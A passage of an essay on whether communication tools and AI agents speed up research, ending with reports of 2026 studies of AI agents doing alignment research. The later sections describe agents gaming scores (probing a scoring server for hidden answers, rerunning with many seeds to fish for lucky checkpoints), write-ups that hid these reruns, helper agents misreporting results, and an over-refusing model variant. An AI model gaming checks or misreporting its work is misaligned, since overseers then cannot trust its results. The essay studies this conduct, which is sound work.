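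Even where individual scientists published more, the total number of papers may not have risen. A joint paper counts once for each author, and BITNET also increased the number of new co-authors, by 13% at the mid-ranked institutions. If two scientists who each write two papers a year alone start writing three a year together, each one's count rises by 50%, but the total falls from four to three. The three joint papers might well be better than the four solo ones, but the number of papers per scientist would not measure that.

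### Patents from new teams

Wernsdorf and colleagues avoided this double counting by dividing each patent equally among its inventors. They counted university-owned patents whose inventors lived within 15 miles of a campus, and compared campuses that already had BITNET with campuses that joined later. Before a university joined, its patenting moved in line with that of later joiners, so the parallel-trends assumption looks reasonable. Its patents began to increase in the year after it joined, and the gap with later joiners widened over the next few years.

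The average increase was 0.3 patents a year for every 100,000 people living nearby, which is 34% of the average for connected universities after they joined. But many universities hardly patented, and a model based on proportional changes gave an increase of about 11%, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

Most of the increase, 0.18 of the 0.3 additional patents, came from teams with at least one new member. Teams whose members had all patented together before produced 0.05, and inventors working alone produced 0.07. Almost all of the increase was in patents that cited a scientific article or cited another patent that did. Fields gained roughly in proportion to how much they already patented. The largest proportional gain was in electrical engineering, the field in which Agrawal and Goldfarb found more collaboration.

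Universities outside cities gained far more than those in cities. A university in a small town has few potential partners nearby, so it has more to gain from new contacts anywhere. This is compatible with Agrawal and Goldfarb's finding that email did most for engineers who were near each other, because they looked at the distance between two partners, whereas Wernsdorf and colleagues looked at how many people live around a university.

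The additional patents seem to have been somewhat less valuable than the others. After a university joined, later patents cited its average patent about 13% less, and the wording of its science-based patents became more similar to that of existing ones. Total citations to its patents still rose, so the additional patents had some value, but counting patents alone overstates the gain.

Wernsdorf and colleagues also tested other explanations. If BITNET had merely arrived in places that were booming, nearby companies should have patented more too. The estimated effect for companies was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for universities. Another possible cause is the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, which made it easier for American universities to own inventions from federally funded research. Many universities set up technology transfer offices to handle their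 patents. Universities without such an office also patented more after joining BITNET, so the Act is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Those with an office gained more, possibly because new ideas lead to more patents only if someone has the time and skill to file them.

The number of patents has no fixed limit, unlike the space in seven journals, so this study is the best evidence here that email increased output instead of just changing who produced it. But if inventors at connected universities dropped their partners at unconnected ones, the comparison would exaggerate the total gain, because one group's output would rise while the other's fell. The result may also be specific to universities. Wernsdorf and colleagues note that Forman and van Zeebroeck (2012) found no effect on inventors' productivity when companies adopted basic internet access.

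### When scientists lost contact

The First World War allows the opposite test, because it suddenly made foreign research hard to get. Scientists in the Allied countries, including Britain, France and later the United States, lost touch with scientists in the Central Powers, including Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists kept their German and Austrian colleagues out of most international conferences, in a boycott that officially lasted until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how this break affected research in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*.

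Harvard's librarians stamped journals when they arrived, and the stamps show how much the First World War slowed delivery. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach the library. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists also held far fewer large international congresses, with 443 between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

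After the First World War began in 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the other side fell by about 85% relative to work from the author's own country. Scientists continued to cite the other side's pre-war research as before, which suggests that they mostly did not know about the newer work, rather than refusing to cite it out of hostility.

To see how this affected output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the other side's best research with fields that had relied on research at home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to work from the other side, mainly Germany, while American biologists relied more on work from their own country. After 1914, the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

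Access to the very best work mattered most. Iaria and colleagues ranked research by its citations to date. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Scientists who had relied on the other side's best work also produced less research that led to a Nobel nomination. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents, as "magnetron" did thousands of times.

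The output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as that of the other half. BITNET showed nearly the reverse pattern, at least for the number of papers, since scientists at the top institutions gained nothing. Both findings can be right, because the war took away scientific contact, whereas leading scientists in the 1980s already had good libraries, conferences and colleagues, so cheaper contact added little. If so, the harm from losing contact is a poor guide to the benefit of having more of it.

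The study's main weakness is that the world war changed much more than the delivery of journals. Many chemists, for example, went to work on weapons. Iaria and colleagues also compared scientists within the same broad field and on the same side of the war, repeated the analysis without chemists, and used more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether scientists who had relied on foreign work were more likely to die. The results held up in these checks. But the war interrupted journals, letters and conferences at once, so the study cannot show which of them mattered most.

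Iaria and colleagues think the main barrier to access has changed since then. Scientists can now get papers easily, but they have to work out which of the millions published each year are at the frontier.

### What letters and email did not replace

Cheap letters and email did not make meetings unnecessary. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, studied chemists in pairs of American cities that a low-cost airline had newly connected. Collaboration between the cities rose by 30% to 110%, even though email was already available for most of the period. If email had been a full substitute for visits, cheaper flights should have made little difference.

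Researchers also have to find the right partner before they can write to them. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They invited medical researchers at Harvard to compete for grants and assigned them at random to 90-minute sessions where they could share ideas. Two researchers who attended the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, although the chance for any given pair remained well below 1%. The researchers worked for the same institution and could already email each other for free, yet many useful partnerships apparently did not form until someone brought the two people together in person.

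The table compares the studies by the part of research each change affected. None of them measured how much sound new knowledge a whole field produced.

| Change | Stage that became easier | What moved | What the study did not measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penny Post (science) | Learning about and discussing others' work | About 70% of the fall in citations with postage disappeared | Whether scientists produced more |
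| Penny Post (inventions) | Exchanging ideas between towns | Patents rose by 2.2–3.3% for a typical difference in access | The gain for the whole country |
| BITNET (engineering) | Working with people elsewhere | Collaboration between universities rose by about 40% | Total output, since the journals were fixed |
| BITNET (life sciences) | Working with people elsewhere | Women and scientists at mid-ranked institutions published more | The number of separate papers |
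| BITNET (inventions) | Forming new teams | University patents rose by 11% or 34%, depending on the model, with fewer citations each | Research that did not lead to patents |
| War and boycott | None: reading and meeting became harder | American biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to biologists' | Which lost form of contact mattered most |
| Cheaper flights | Meeting in person | Collaboration between cities rose by 30–110% | The pace of chemistry as a whole |
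| Sessions at Harvard | Finding a partner | Joint grant applications rose by 75% | What the joint projects achieved |

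## What can that history tell us about AI?

The history of post and email can be used to support two opposite forecasts about AI, but both arguments are missing steps. Optimists can point out that easier contact led some researchers to collaborate, publish or patent more, so a tool that makes many more parts of research easier should have a larger effect. Pessimists can reply that science as a whole does not seem to have sped up as email, search engines and online journals spread.

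### Did the gains add up?

The pessimists' best evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the output of new ideas divided by the number of researchers. Ideas are hard to count, so for the US economy the paper uses the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the estimated number of researchers rose 23-fold while total factor productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

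The pattern was similar in narrower areas. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell on 20 of the 21 measures that Bloom and colleagues list, which cover the whole economy, chips, crops, medicine and companies.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, call this kind of gap the "production-progress paradox". The number of scientific papers published per year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress stayed constant or slowed by every measure Narayanan and Kapoor could find. They think AI is likely to widen the gap, and they compare AI tools that help people produce more papers to extra lanes on a highway where a toll booth is causing the delay.

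Clancy's review, also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, describes problems with these measures. One is that Bloom and colleagues ask whether constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. From 1980 to 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields were rising, the same yearly gain went from 1.5% growth to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third on this measure, even though the same effort was adding the same amount of corn. Another problem is that total factor productivity growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research, such as people spending more on services.

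Measures of scientific progress are also hard to interpret. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old at the time of the prize, and the figure is now closer to 50%. Scientists may be making fewer great discoveries, or recognition may be taking longer. But Clancy finds few exceptions to the pattern that steady percentage gains take more and more effort, so bad measurement probably does not explain all of the trend.

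Even if the decline is real, it may have little to do with the internet, because problems may have become harder. Narayanan and Kapoor think harder problems explain only part of the slowdown, since new fields keep opening up with easy problems. Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes: companies doing more research merely to defend their market position, and governments funding less basic research.

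Research productivity fell more slowly than its long-run trend while the internet was spreading. At the average rate of decline, it would have fallen about threefold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Instead it fell by a factor of 1.7, and it rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s. Better communication may have helped, but so may many other things in those years, and nobody knows what would have happened without the internet.

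Modest gains would also be nearly invisible in such data. If email and the web had given research productivity a one-time boost of 20%, a decline of 5.3% a year would have cancelled it in about three and a half years. Even a doubling would have offset only 13 years of decline.

Fast progress in some industries can also coexist with slow progress overall. A study of 462 American manufacturing industries, described in a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, found that an industry's productivity grew more slowly when its suppliers advanced at very different rates. The estimates imply that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if this unevenness had stayed at its 1977–1987 level. The finding is a correlation, but it fits the weak-links model.

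So the aggregate record is a reason to doubt that cheap communication transformed science. It can't show that it failed to help.

### What stayed scarce once access was cheap?

Someone still has to read the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when more papers appear than anyone can read, scientists fall back on famous ones and overlook new ideas. They say search tools such as Google Scholar already seem to have this effect, but the evidence is disputed.

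The dispute began with Evans (2008), *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, which used a database of 34 million articles and found that as more journal issues came online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated on fewer of them. According to The Economist, as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, each extra year of back issues online lowered the average age of cited articles by one month. Evans's explanation was that searching and following links takes researchers straight to prevailing opinion. This is efficient, but a field may reach consensus too early and build on a narrower range of ideas.

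Timing complicates this analysis because journals went online while citation habits were already changing, and articles of certain ages often went online before others. In a later paper with a co-author, Evans used the same approach to estimate that easier access raised citations in economics and business by 26%. McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, got a similar figure from 100 journals, but it disappeared once they controlled fully for the year and for the age of the articles. Only the digital archive JSTOR had a clear effect, of about 10%. In a 2011 version of the paper, JSTOR's boost was about the same for often-cited and rarely cited articles, which is evidence against narrowing.

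*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) found that citations were spreading out. In the natural sciences and engineering, 80% of citations went to the top 23% of papers from 1990 and to the top 28% of papers from 2005. Larivière and his colleagues concede that they did not test the effect of online access, so citations might have spread out even more without it.

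Whether citations appear to have become more concentrated depends on whether uncited papers are counted. Suppose two papers have ten citations each and eight have none. Later, the eight have one each and the first two still have ten. Citations are now more widely spread, but they look more concentrated if uncited papers are left out, because the earlier count includes only two equal papers and the later one includes ten very unequal ones. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found this pattern in data from 1980 to 2020. Concentration fell by 5–8% when they included uncited papers, but rose by 4–7% when they excluded those papers and worked from reference lists.

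Individual papers may even have become broader. *Online accessibility of academic articles and the diversity of economics* (Boppart and Staub, 2012) looked at articles in 50 economics journals from 1991 to 2009. For each article, it counted how many citations a reader would have to follow to get from one work in the reference list to another. When more of the relevant literature was online, economists cited works that were further apart and wrote articles that covered more subjects.

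That result could be true even if Evans were right about whole fields. If ten economists who had each read everything on a different library shelf switched to reading the most famous paper from each of the ten shelves, each would read more widely, but together they would read far less. McCabe and Snyder (2021) provide some evidence for this kind of narrowing. In their study of over 200,000 science articles, making articles free to read raised citations to the most-cited ones and lowered citations to the least-cited. Perhaps people who can easily read a weak paper are less inclined to cite it, in which case the concentration of citations would be a good thing.

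On balance, Evans's claim that online journals narrowed science has not held up well. But none of these studies measured how much people read, so they are poor evidence about attention.

The randomised experiment in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) comes closer. Thompson and Hanley paid doctoral students to write 43 Wikipedia articles on topics from graduate chemistry courses that the encyclopedia did not yet cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and withheld the rest. They then compared the wording of all 43 with papers published in 50 chemistry journals before and after the upload. New papers became less similar to the withheld articles as the literature moved on, but their similarity to the uploaded articles fell much less. The difference was about one in every 300 meaningful words.

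The students had taken their topics from textbooks and course syllabuses, so most of this knowledge was already available. A short, free summary still changed what chemists wrote, which suggests that finding and digesting the knowledge had been the obstacle. But some chemists may have lacked access to journals. The effect was mostly larger in poorer countries, but Thompson and Hanley found none in the poorest quarter, which published very little.

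The effect appeared only in the bottom half of journals by impact factor, presumably because chemists publishing in the top half already knew the material or were working on things too new for an encyclopedia. The papers closest to the uploaded articles were not cited more than those closest to the withheld ones, so there is no sign that they were better.

Making knowledge easily available does little if few people look at it. Thompson and Hanley also tried their experiment with 45 econometrics articles, which averaged only about 100 views a month, compared with over 4,400 for the chemistry articles. That was too few for any effect to show.

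### Where the comparison breaks down

Letters and email moved knowledge from one person to another. Henslow could post instructions to a hundred farmers, but the farmers still had to do the experiment. An AI agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and analyse the results, so it adds to the supply of research labour. This is the most important difference, so the effects of post and email are not an upper limit on what AI could do.

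AI can also work on stages of research that email did not speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about AI's overall effect on science, describe projects that use it to find errors in published papers, and they have built tests for agents that reproduce papers automatically. They also accept that AI can help people understand a proof. An agent can read every paper in a small field, which no person has time to do. If agents became good enough at checking and explaining, the stages after writing would speed up too, and a queue might never form.

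Email is also useless to someone whose colleagues don't have it, so BITNET increased collaboration only once both universities had joined. A laboratory can use AI even if no one else does, so its gains may come sooner. But BITNET's benefits were shared almost by definition, whereas a company can keep its agents' discoveries to itself.

Another problem is that economists measured papers, citations and patents, none of which show whether a result is true. If email had led scientists to publish more papers with the same or a larger share of errors, most of the studies would have recorded a gain. This matters more with AI because AI can introduce errors of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor report that even before generative AI, the use of machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. In alignment research, a false result that makes a dangerous system look safe could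 be worse than no result, yet it would count as progress if progress were measured by the number of papers.

Email also took two to three years to have its largest effect on collaboration, and BITNET did much the same thing at the end of the decade as at the beginning. But AI companies replace their models within months, so a careful estimate of one model's effect on science may be out of date before other researchers have had time to cite the papers written with its help. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a related objection, that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about language models like those of July 2025, while the AI leaders they criticise were making predictions about very different future systems. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the parts of their argument about people. A better model does not give referees more time to review papers, and universities may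 go on rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish.

### When universities got computers

Computers are a closer precedent for AI than email because they did some of the research work themselves. Before 1945, scientists did their calculations by hand or with mechanical calculators. Between 1945 and 1970, the number of calculations a machine could do per second rose about 100,000-fold.

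*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traces 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities from 1950 to 1970. Early computers were so expensive that universities got them at different times, and until the late 1960s few scientists could use one at another university. The paper could therefore compare universities that had a computer with those that did not yet have one.

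They also compared subjects within each university that relied heavily on calculation with subjects that did not. If a university was simply growing, both kinds should have grown. To avoid picking subjects that became fashionable because of computers, they classified each subject by how much calculation its papers contained in 1940–1944, before any university had a computer.

| Subjects compared | Change in papers | Change in citations |
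| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical sciences: calculation-heavy subfields relative to the others | +15% | +22% |
| Social sciences: calculation-heavy subfields relative to the others | +10% | +32% |
| A subject with more calculation than 90% of subjects | +31% | +51% per paper |
| A subject with more calculation than only 10% of subjects | +17% | +24% per paper |

These gains are substantial and came within a few years, but they are tiny next to a 100,000-fold increase in calculating speed. Under Amdahl's law, a 31% gain from nearly instant calculation would mean that calculation had taken up only about a quarter of the work. That estimate is crude because computers also made new kinds of research possible, and a count of papers gives such research no extra weight. In 1922, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson laid out a method for forecasting the weather by calculation, but it was not feasible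 by hand. A team first made it work in 1950, on the early computer ENIAC. In 1958, a computer helped John Kendrew work out the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, work that later won a Nobel Prize.

Other caveats point in the opposite direction. Subjects with little calculation also gained 17%, which may mean that computers were useful almost everywhere, or that expanding universities were more likely to buy them. A university with a new computer may also have attracted numerate scientists from other universities, in which case those universities lost some of what it gained.

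Papers that used computers were cited about 20% more than others and were about 50% more likely to be among the top 1%. This may partly reflect differences between the scientists who wrote them. Scientists who took up computers published four times as many papers as those who did not, and they were already ahead before their university had a computer. The comparisons between universities are therefore more trustworthy.

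Computers also changed which questions scientists asked. Research moved towards subjects that suited calculation, and within universities the share of papers based on simulation, new methods and theory rose. The share of empirical papers fell, although their number kept growing. AI may be having a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Hao and colleagues' study of six fields, in which papers that used AI were more likely to solve known problems and less likely to raise new ones.

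For alignment research, the equivalent would be a shift towards crisp tasks, such as raising a score on an honesty test, and away from fuzzy ones, such as asking whether the test measures honesty at all. In the 1950s such a shift did little obvious harm, since a university could do more numerical physics without anyone needing its historians to keep up. But an overall safety assessment needs both kinds of work, so it might improve very little even if agents did ten times as much crisp work.

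### What the history does and does not predict

The best-supported prediction is that AI will help some researchers more than others. In every case, the people who gained most were those who had lacked whatever became easier to get. Email helped life scientists outside the top universities, Wikipedia helped chemists publishing in lesser journals, and computers helped fields that had been doing calculations by hand. By the same reasoning, AI labour should most help small alignment groups that have good questions but too few programmers, provided they can pay for it. It should help less when researchers are waiting for a decision or for access to a model.

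Early gains are also likely to come from new combinations of existing knowledge before discoveries. Much of the extra patenting after BITNET came from new teams, and the average patent was somewhat less valuable than before. Economists with online journals combined more distant literatures. The first computer weather forecast carried out an idea almost thirty years old. But this order isn't strict, since Kendrew's protein structure came only seven years after the first American universities got computers. AI agents might move from combining knowledge to making discoveries much faster than that.

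Pressure should also shift to the people who select, check and absorb results. The historical evidence for this is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. None of the studies of email or online journals measured how long referees took or how much they missed, and the evidence that readers narrowed their attention is contested. The prediction rests mainly on the reasoning that a backlog grows when results arrive faster than people can process them, but AI might also increase the capacity to judge results.

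We can't use history to estimate how much AI will speed up research. The measured effects of communication tools vary widely, and nearly all of them are one group's gain relative to another's, which can differ greatly from the gain to a whole field. Nobody could use them to forecast the effect of a tool that also does the research. The falling productivity of research doesn't rule out a large speedup. It reflects decades in which the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year, whereas a company with enough computing power could add thousands of AI researchers in a week.

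## What have AI agents achieved in alignment research so far, and where did they fall short?

In 2026, several teams gave AI research agents a problem, computing power and a few days, then recorded which parts of the work the agents could do. The agents rarely got stuck writing code or running experiments. Their results depended much more on whether people had already defined a score to measure progress on the problem.

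### A hard problem with a single score

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs) first worked on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and their feedback will then contain mistakes they cannot see. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak "teacher" model label training examples, often wrongly, and training a stronger "student" model on those labels. They want the student to end up much better than its teacher.

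Wen and colleagues used a student about eight times the size of its teacher. In the main task, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the same student scores after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80% (both numbers are invented). A PGR of 0.23 would then mean the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

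Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing findings on a forum and sending predictions to a server that scored them. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

That comparison favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data. In one extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, picked the luckiest, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this.

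Tests on other data show the gain was not just luck. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result on programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

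The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up it had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the best method may never have been tried on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's own judgements too crudely for the method to use, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting them. The result is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale, but there is no evidence yet that they succeed.

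The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent had the student choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. On programming questions, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. Some extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, submitting again and checking whether the score rose.

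No one on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on unfamiliar data, a standard way to catch shortcuts, did not reliably help because some shortcuts worked there too. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found these tricks.

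People therefore still chose the question, built the datasets and defined the score at the start of the project, and looked for cheating and ran the transfer tests at the end. The agents did everything in between. Checking the agents' methods did not yet take much effort, because most of them were simple. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have spent inventing them.

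### Ten known faults

Researchers can study weak-to-strong supervision without fixing anything in a real model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten faults out of small open models, a task closer to everyday alignment work. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

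For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a training method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and train the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the model and posted the result on a shared leaderboard. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and an AI monitor read their code to enforce this.

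Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. The team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each one, then took the geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 64% of the gap on one and 36% on the other would score 48%, while one that closed 90% on the first and nothing on the second would score zero.

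On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the untrained model in almost all audits, in which another AI system invents situations meant to provoke the fault.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work on technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

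The team rightly does not regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea, but they never saw how it scored and could not revise it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. An agent whose ideas failed in this way could read the scores and try something else.

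The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all of them were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would beat the average by more than two and a half standard deviations. The results on unseen benchmarks show that the gains over the untrained model were real, but not how large the agents' lead over the researchers was.

The agents' main advantage seems to have been that they could test many ideas cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took eight hours cost $1,200 before it was tested. Five agents working for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, cost about $960 plus the GPUs and produced about 150 tested ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were much the same. Both trained the model to answer a question under pressure as it would without pressure.

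The study also shows how much the agents' results depended on the tests that people had set up. When the researchers let agents optimize for a single benchmark of prompt injection, a trick that hides instructions in the text a model is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score. It closed only 2% on one related benchmark and made the score worse on another (−12%). The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, using three benchmarks and assigning each to a different team of agents. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

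In another run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The version with the highest safety score got 48, but it also refused more harmless requests. The team had foreseen this and added a check against it, so the official winner was a version that scored 22. Without the check, the agents would have delivered the less helpful version.

Some of the tests were too weak. The check on general abilities could detect a drop in instruction following only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered instruction following on all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The audits also suggest that a higher place on the leaderboard did not always mean better behaviour. For deception, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Chen and colleagues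 ran this comparison on only two faults, so it remains unclear whether the later part of the search was wasted.

Cheating was less common than in April. The team found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In most of the 39, agents retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The new safeguards probably helped reduce cheating, but Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

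In the most realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, the reverse of the usual arrangement. That model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. The training needed only about 2,400 examples.

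This is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4, but the agent was optimizing for the same audit that produced the 65%, whereas Anthropic's own training presumably had many other goals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper version of the study, adds that the team treated and measured only ten faults, so the result does not directly apply to alignment overall.

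### Do the agents need research taste?

The two Anthropic studies' findings seem to conflict on how much direction agents need. In the April study, agents recovered much more of the gap when each was assigned a different starting point. Without this, they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. In the August study, Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

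How specific the directions were may explain the difference. In April, the team deliberately gave agents different vague directions, such as using tools to examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. In August, agents had to implement one specific idea faithfully before trying others. The April agents also made much slower progress when the team had Claude write a large stock of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible did not work. A rigid sequence of steps also hurt, because it stopped agents from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

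The August problems also had well-known remedies, and every run started with a survey of them. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published approach. Variety may matter less when agents start with a good approach. Chen and colleagues tried to create variety on jailbreaks by giving five agents five different human ideas, but the agents converged again within about 20 attempts and did no better than the others. The two studies also used different models, and the newer model may have needed less help.

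Based on the April result, Anthropic suggests that the sheer number of ideas AI agents can test might make up for the research taste they are often said to lack, because agents that test ideas very cheaply may stumble on what an expert would have guessed. The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

The August study offers some support. When the team let agents train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, the winning methods for flattery and power seeking scored at least as well as before, and AI judges now rated them more novel than the researchers' ideas. In the audits, however, the surprising method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

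But taste includes deciding which question is worth pursuing and what would count as an answer, as well as choosing a method. In both studies, people had made the first two decisions before the agents started. Making many attempts can replace taste only when each attempt can be scored quickly and reliably. If an expert needs several days to judge each one, a thousand mediocre attempts just add to the experts' work.

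### Agents with less to go on

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a method and not just improve a score in small steps (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a method as good as self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

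Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models still submitted write-ups that implied success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until one got a better result by chance. Fable 5's notes describe its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Anyone who wanted to use the results would have had to check every one, which would have used up some of the time the agents saved.

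Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, already seemed to know the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These difficulties are more surprising than the failure to invent SDPO, since agents are supposed to be best at code and experiments, but getting a new training method to work is evidently harder than getting a program to run.

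The test is also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and nobody knows how many good researchers would have found something equally useful with the same 3,000 hours. SDPO is also only one method, so the 15% is weak evidence of how agents would do on others.

An experiment led by researchers at Princeton used no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model fees, and additional GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. One question, which was close to alignment research, was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that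 a model for tables can handle.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The literature reviews also impressed the original authors, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas.

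The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their best hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

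AI reviewers had pointed out many of these faults during the work, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But the agents gave serious objections about the same weight as minor ones, and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better experiment. Neither started over, even though both finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

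Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are better at judging research than at producing it. If so, the reviews could be used to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

Unlike the agents in the Epoch test, these agents did not inflate their results, possibly because they had no score to raise. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the lead agent caught all five cases of helper agents misreporting results. The persona study also found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad habit spreads to unrelated conversations. This was a small finding, but it interested the study's reviewer.

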